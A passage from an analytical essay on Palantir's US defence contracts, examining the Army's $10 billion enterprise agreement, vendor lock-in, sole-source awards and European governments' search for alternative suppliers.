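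Karp and Zamiska partly concede this in their preface, saying that they offer only the beginnings of a theory and hope to start a discussion about national purpose. That is a fair defence of an unfinished philosophy, but it is less satisfactory when they also tell engineers that they already have an obligation.

Palantir's leaders are open to the charge of self-interest. The company reported nearly $2 billion in revenue from the US government in 2025, according to Yildirim's *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (2026). Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024) notes that Palantir calls itself the first software prime contractor, one that deals directly with the government. Shoebridge (2024), in *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover*, found Sankar's diagnosis compelling but pointed out that Sankar "has a dog in the fight".

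Karp and Zamiska admit that mixing business with national purpose makes many people uneasy, but reply that "purity comes at a cost". They argue that people who build important technology have a responsibility to defend their opinions in public. This answers the objection that executives should keep quiet, but the conflict of interest remains, so there is good reason to want figures from someone other than Palantir.

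### The public case in 2026

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X, covering subjects from reinstating the military draft to Silicon Valley's moral duty to help defend the country. The post had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). DW reported that some critics called it "techno-fascism". In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Ben Werdmuller says Karp wants to rearm Germany and Japan, and argues that this would raise tensions from which Palantir would profit. Many readers of the post evidently didn't see in it the "firm and uncontroversial commitment to liberalism" that the book's preface describes.

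Palantir was meanwhile pressing the procurement claim against the Defense Intelligence Agency, alleging that the agency was spending heavily to build its MARS database from scratch, with unreliable results. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a senior Trump national security official who expected "swift action" to give any company a fair chance to compete. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push* reports that Palantir had objected to a planned sole-source award in the earlier Prometheus dispute. The principle of competition is sound, though Palantir has itself accepted awards made without it.

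Palantir's account of its software's benefits changed during the year. In March, Sankar stressed speed. "How do you do 2,000 strikes in 48 hours?" he asked in an interview reported in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, crediting the technology along with the troops. By November, the company was stressing the protection of civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this shift to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington.

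Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises TIME's findings. A week after Democrats swept the midterm elections, Palantir circulated a white paper among officials and military experts. In it, the company promised features that would "proactively" identify and reduce harm to civilians. The features appeared to address flaws that had contributed to a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February. The strike killed more than 150 civilians, over 100 of them children. US forces used Palantir's technology in the strike, but the company denies direct responsibility.

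The timing suggests a political motive, and Palantir also hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser that month. But the idea was not new. In a letter of 6 March, Palantir (2026) wrote that it had begun building principles of humanitarian law into its defence platform several years earlier, without a government mandate. If that is true, it favours commercial suppliers, because they can add a safeguard before officials require it.

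It is unclear whether the safeguards work. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to Newsroom America's summary, TIME reported that experts on international law and armed conflict criticised the new pitch, and that Palantir's claims are hard to assess because its software lacks independent oversight. Sankar maintains that the government can obtain the protections it wants by contract. It could ask for a right to independent testing as one of them.

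## The Army's 2025 enterprise agreement and the dispute over lock-in

The terms the Pentagon can get from Palantir depend partly on whether it could switch to another supplier. That question became more pressing on 31 July 2025, when the Army announced an enterprise agreement with the company worth up to $10 billion over ten years. An enterprise agreement is a single contract under which a whole organisation buys a supplier's products on common terms, replacing many separate contracts. Critics worry about vendor lock-in, in which changing supplier would be so expensive or slow that it weakens the customer's bargaining position.

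### What the Army agreed to

The agreement merged 75 contracts. Palantir was the prime contractor on 15 of them and a subcontractor on the other 60, according to Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). When the Army buys Palantir's software through another company, that company can add its own charge. The U.S. Army (2025) said the merger would remove such "pass-through fees" and set volume discounts for up to ten years. Other Pentagon agencies can also order under the agreement, within the same $10 billion ceiling. The Army described the ceiling as the contract's maximum potential value, "not any specific obligations or commitments".

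Danielle Moyer, who runs the Army's contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground, told Breaking Defense that the Army had to pay only a guaranteed minimum, but did not disclose the amount. She compared the agreement to an "a la carte menu", from which the Army can order single products instead of a package with tools it won't use. If a competitor offered something better, she said, the Army could leave "without any repercussions". The Army was negotiating another 10 to 15 such agreements for commercial software.

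The orders so far show how the agreement's ceiling differs from spending. Federal Compass' *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS* lists orders up to the end of December 2025. Voidly, a site that republishes records from the government's spending database, lists some later ones. The figures below are obligations, which are amounts the government has legally committed to pay.

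| Orders under the agreement | Obligated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All orders to the end of December 2025 | $414.1 million | Federal Compass |
| Added to the main Maven order by March 2026 | $17.6 million | Voidly |
| Added to an existing Army order by February 2026 | $47.7 million | Voidly |
| New Navy order, February 2026 | $56.0 million | Voidly |
| New order for Pentagon transaction data, February 2026 | $45.2 million | Voidly |
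| Total | $580.6 million | |

The total is a minimum, since it leaves out some smaller orders from 2026. It is about 6% of the ceiling, so headlines about a $10 billion deal overstated what the government had committed. But those orders came within only eight months, and at the same pace they would total about $8.7 billion over ten years. This projection is crude, because nearly half the money is for one Maven order that runs until May 2029. Still, the Army might approach the ceiling.

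The Army's claim of savings is plausible, since bulk buyers usually pay less and cutting out resellers removes their markup. But its announcement gave no figure, and much of Palantir's military pricing is said to be classified, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. Volume discounts make it harder for rivals to win a single order, because they have to beat Palantir's discounted price.

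According to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025), the agreement came four months after the Army cancelled plans for a Modern Software Development contract, also worth $10 billion. The timing fits a shift from paying for development to buying licences, though it doesn't show that the Palantir agreement replaced the cancelled contract.

### How a customer becomes locked in

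Moyer was talking about the contract when she said the Army could leave without repercussions. Lock-in usually comes from the work that customers do after they sign:

1. Engineers map the customer's records onto the platform's own model of units, equipment, places and events.
2. Other agencies and contractors connect their systems to the platform.
3. Staff build their daily work around it and train on it.
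4. Security officials approve it for classified networks, and a replacement would need its own approval.
5. When the licence runs out, the agency finds that only the current supplier can do the work, and buys again without competition.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The first four steps also make the platform useful, so a successful system will tend to be harder to leave than a failed one.

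The best official description of the process comes from Britain. In December 2025 the UK defence ministry announced a three-year, £240.6 million agreement with Palantir, awarded without competition. Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025) explains that changing supplier would mean rebuilding the data architecture, getting new security accreditation and retraining staff. It adds that a change would disrupt military operations and reduce the ministry's ability to work with NATO allies that use Palantir. The ministry had reason to stress these problems, because British law allows a direct award where a change of supplier would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties". Even so, it is significant that a large military customer legally justified the award by the difficulty of switching.

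The Pentagon has published nothing as explicit about its own switching costs. But Maven has so many users and connected data sources that retraining the users and reconnecting the data would probably be large jobs.

Palantir's answer to the first two steps is that its platforms are open. Its *Interoperability* says that they build on open data standards, store all data in the original format, and connect to other companies' data, AI and workflow systems. If so, a customer could take its records to a rival, but it would still need to move the logic built on them, such as the rules that turn a detection into a target nomination. Palantir's *Foundry Interoperability Impact Study* reports that an unnamed agency tested this with Foundry, the company's general data platform, and found that it could export data, logic and descriptions of the data, while the rival platform in the test could not export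 logic. This is the right kind of test, but the study is Palantir's own marketing, and the agency would also need to show that another product could run what it exported.

Palantir also presents itself as protection against lock-in to AI models. In CX Today's *Palantir Says Sovereign AI Demand Is Climbing as Enterprises Fear Lock-In*, Karp says customers want guidance on working with different kinds of models. The Pentagon learned the value of being able to swap models when it tried to replace Claude, but a customer that swaps models inside Palantir's platform still depends on the platform.

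### Buying again without competition

HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the enterprise agreement as "Not Competed", with one bid received, on the ground that only one company could provide the product. It has the same entry for a $3.2 million Maven order from January 2026, and it lists the earlier Maven contract as sole-source too.

These entries are weaker evidence than they look, because only Palantir licenses its software and an order for it will nearly always have a single source. The important decision is the agency's earlier one about whether it needs Palantir's product or could use any product that does the job. FASA's commercial preference was meant to keep that question open.

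In June 2025, before the enterprise agreement, the Army ordered $14.9 million of software from Palantir for Capability Drop 2, the data and analytics part of the modernisation of its intelligence system, DCGS-A. According to HigherGov, the Army used a contract that let several approved suppliers compete for each order, but only Palantir bid. In March 2026 the Army ordered Capability Drop 2 licences and support worth up to $38.7 million under the enterprise agreement, and HigherGov lists that order as sole-source. The agreement therefore removed a chance to compete that only Palantir had used in 2025. The immediate loss was small, but a rival that had improved its product by 2026 would have had no order to bid on.

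In 2025 BAE Systems, a rival defence contractor, protested to GAO over Palantir's production contract for GARNET, a platform on which intelligence analysts can build their own data tools. Palantir had developed GARNET with the Army Research Lab under an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that military agencies use for prototypes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) then gave Palantir the production contract without competition, relying on 10 U.S.C. 3204(a)(1), which applies when no other source or solution can meet the need.

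The NGA responded by keeping the award and changing its legal basis, according to Washington Technology's *New defense law helps NGA fend off contract protest*. It used 10 U.S.C. 4022(f), which lets an agency move from a prototype to production without a new competition if it held one for the prototype, so it no longer had to show that Palantir was the only company able to do the work. The rule makes sense because few companies would compete to build prototypes if they then had to win the same work twice. But it also means that a fairly small early contest can decide a production contract lasting up to five years. The NGA said it would review the contract's scope and duration to promote later competition.

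Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg went further in a one-page memo of 4 August 2026 titled "Funding Palantir". According to DefenseScoop, he told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 2027 and to look for more money through 2028. Feinberg credited the company with helping the Pentagon and its contractors understand delays in making munitions, but he did not specify products, contracts or sources of money. Two people told DefenseScoop that a program that places business executives inside Pentagon procurement had influenced the memo.

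A Pentagon official called the memo "standard practice" and said the department issues similar ones for many companies, but declined to give examples. The memo directs officials to find funds, but they would still need a lawful contract to spend them. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* points out that Feinberg gave none of the usual reasons for skipping competition, such as urgency or a lack of other suppliers. He started with the supplier rather than the need, which is where the law Palantir invoked in 2016 starts.

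Defense One also cites figures from the data company GovTribe showing that Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal contract obligations since 2024, roughly half of it without competition. Across the government, uncompeted contracts made up 14.8% of awards in the first half of 2026. The two shares may not measure the same thing, and some of Palantir's uncompeted work may have followed an earlier competition, as GARNET apparently did. The figures show that Palantir often doesn't have to compete for its federal work, but not how often lock-in is the reason.

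### The NGC2 security memo

A new system must first get security approval, which can protect an incumbent that already has it. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army project to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, leads the $100 million prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks after the award.

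On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. Some outside companies' applications had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to assess. These details come from a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

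Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing security risks. That is a reasonable defence of a prototype, because early reviews are meant to find such problems. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the Army was running code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews on every application before it went into operational use, and that cybersecurity teams kept scanning the software in use.

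Although the memo says little about lock-in directly, it shows that quick commercial development can leave part of the work for later, and that the buyer needs people who can find the gaps. Without them, the Army would have to rely on what its suppliers told it and would struggle to judge a rival's product.

### Whether building would avoid the problem

Government-funded development can also leave the government dependent on a contractor. A company that writes a custom system over ten years may be the only one that understands it, even if the government owns the code. GAO found much the same problem with the C-17 and F-22 aircraft.

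Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, place Palantir in this longer history. They argue that from the late 1970s on, the government gave up its own capacity to develop technology and manage purchases, expecting competition to make innovation cheaper and faster. Instead, the industry consolidated into a handful of companies, and costs did not fall. They see the same pattern with AI and consider it more dangerous, because the military mostly rents systems that shape decisions about whom to strike and has limited ability to inspect them.

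Toh and Mullins would let the Pentagon keep buying commercial technology, but they want it to rebuild enough expertise to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, starting with the data systems that models learn from. They want it to accept the upfront cost and inefficiency of doing so. This seems a better target than owning everything, because a government that controlled how its data are organised could more easily change the software that uses them. But organising the data is a large part of what Palantir sells, so the Pentagon would have to take back some of the most valuable work.

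Toh and Mullins say less about how the Pentagon would recruit and keep such staff, and the history of DCGS-A shows that government-directed development can also go badly.

### What would show that the Army can leave

A customer can test how locked in it is before it wants to leave. It could export a working system, including access permissions and workflow rules, and have another company run it. It could also secure the right to use and share the interfaces through which other systems connect, so that a new supplier would not need Palantir's consent. If Palantir raised renewal prices sharply for established users while offering new ones a discount, that would suggest it knew the established users couldn't leave. The Army has not published the results of any such test under the agreement.

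A British ministry has moved its Homes for Ukraine scheme, which matches refugees with hosts, off Palantir's platform. The scheme began on the platform in 2022. The ministry had planned to look for a different supplier because it expected better value, but changed its mind after investigating, according to UKAuthority's *DLUHC retains Palantir as IT supplier for Homes for Ukraine programme*. In summer 2024 it began building its own system. MHCLG's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026) reports that the team had less than a year to build it and move three years of data, and launched on time in September 2025. The ministry says it is saving millions of pounds a year and that users find the new system simpler.

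This is good evidence that a government team can replace a working Palantir system, even after an earlier attempt to switch had stalled. But the team that built the new system wrote the account, and a housing scheme is much easier to move than a targeting platform on classified networks that allies also use. *Tysk politi dropper kontroversiell Palantir-krigsprogramvare* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026) reports that North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's largest state, also dropped Palantir's police software for a German supplier's in November 2026.

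AI coding tools should make such moves cheaper, since they dramatically cut the cost of rewriting large programs in 2026. They mostly reduce the first of the three main costs the UK defence ministry listed, rebuilding the software. The Army would still have to pay for security accreditation and retraining, and for reconnecting other agencies and allies. A customer that only licenses a product has no source code to translate, so it would have to work out what the product does by observing it. The generated code would also need checking, as the hundreds of unassessed vulnerabilities in NGC2's applications showed. The tools probably help the Army most in bargaining with Palantir, which can no longer assume that a replacement would take years to write.

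### Foreign suppliers and single suppliers

Governments outside the United States also worry that a foreign company or its government could cut off their software or gain access to their data. A remedy for this risk may do nothing about dependence on a single supplier, and vice versa.

In June 2026, British MPs raised concerns about relying on a single supplier and on a foreign one. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) calls that presence an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee urged the government to use a 2027 break clause in Palantir's contract for the National Health Service's data platform, then build a replacement or find a British supplier. It also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026 and compulsory re-competition of contracts, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee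 urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Re-competition would help any customer with a single supplier, including the Pentagon, while choosing a British company would address only the concern about foreign suppliers.

In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, McCluggage, a former government IT director, argues that the committee's report drew attention to the wrong company and that Microsoft, whose software is on every civil servant's desktop, is the bigger problem. He has a point about scale, and it suggests that lock-in is a general feature of large software purchases more than something specific to Palantir.

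Several European armed forces are looking for alternatives to Palantir, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran in November 2026 as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Germany has a shortlist that does not include Palantir. A person familiar with the choice said the candidates would not match Palantir but should meet about 80% of the need within a year. The Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants a European replacement within two years. France is developing a system called Arcadia with several suppliers and aims to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027. NATO's top commander, an American general, said he had yet to find anything that combines such varied data as flexibly as Maven.

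Adopting Arcadia, the French system, could ease one of the two worries without easing the other. Internal German notes, described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*, warn that it could replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. Berlin wants its own platform that can exchange information with Arcadia. Shared standards for that exchange would ease both worries, but this approach means paying for two platforms.

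By contrast, Poland's defence ministry signed a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System on 27 November 2026, worth about $300 million, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland's deal with Palantir* (2026). The ministry says the data will stay on Polish military infrastructure and that Palantir will have no access to it and no way to shut the system down remotely. Critics objected that the purchase would deepen dependence on the United States and weaken European alternatives, and protesters had demanded an independent audit.

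Days later, Karp accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology (Oren, 2026, *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). He has a point if the missing 20% of Germany's requirement matters in a war. Poland avoids that risk, and its safeguards, if they work as described, also address much of the fear of foreign control. But the safeguards alone would not give Poland a second supplier when the contract ends, after its officers have spent five years learning Maven.
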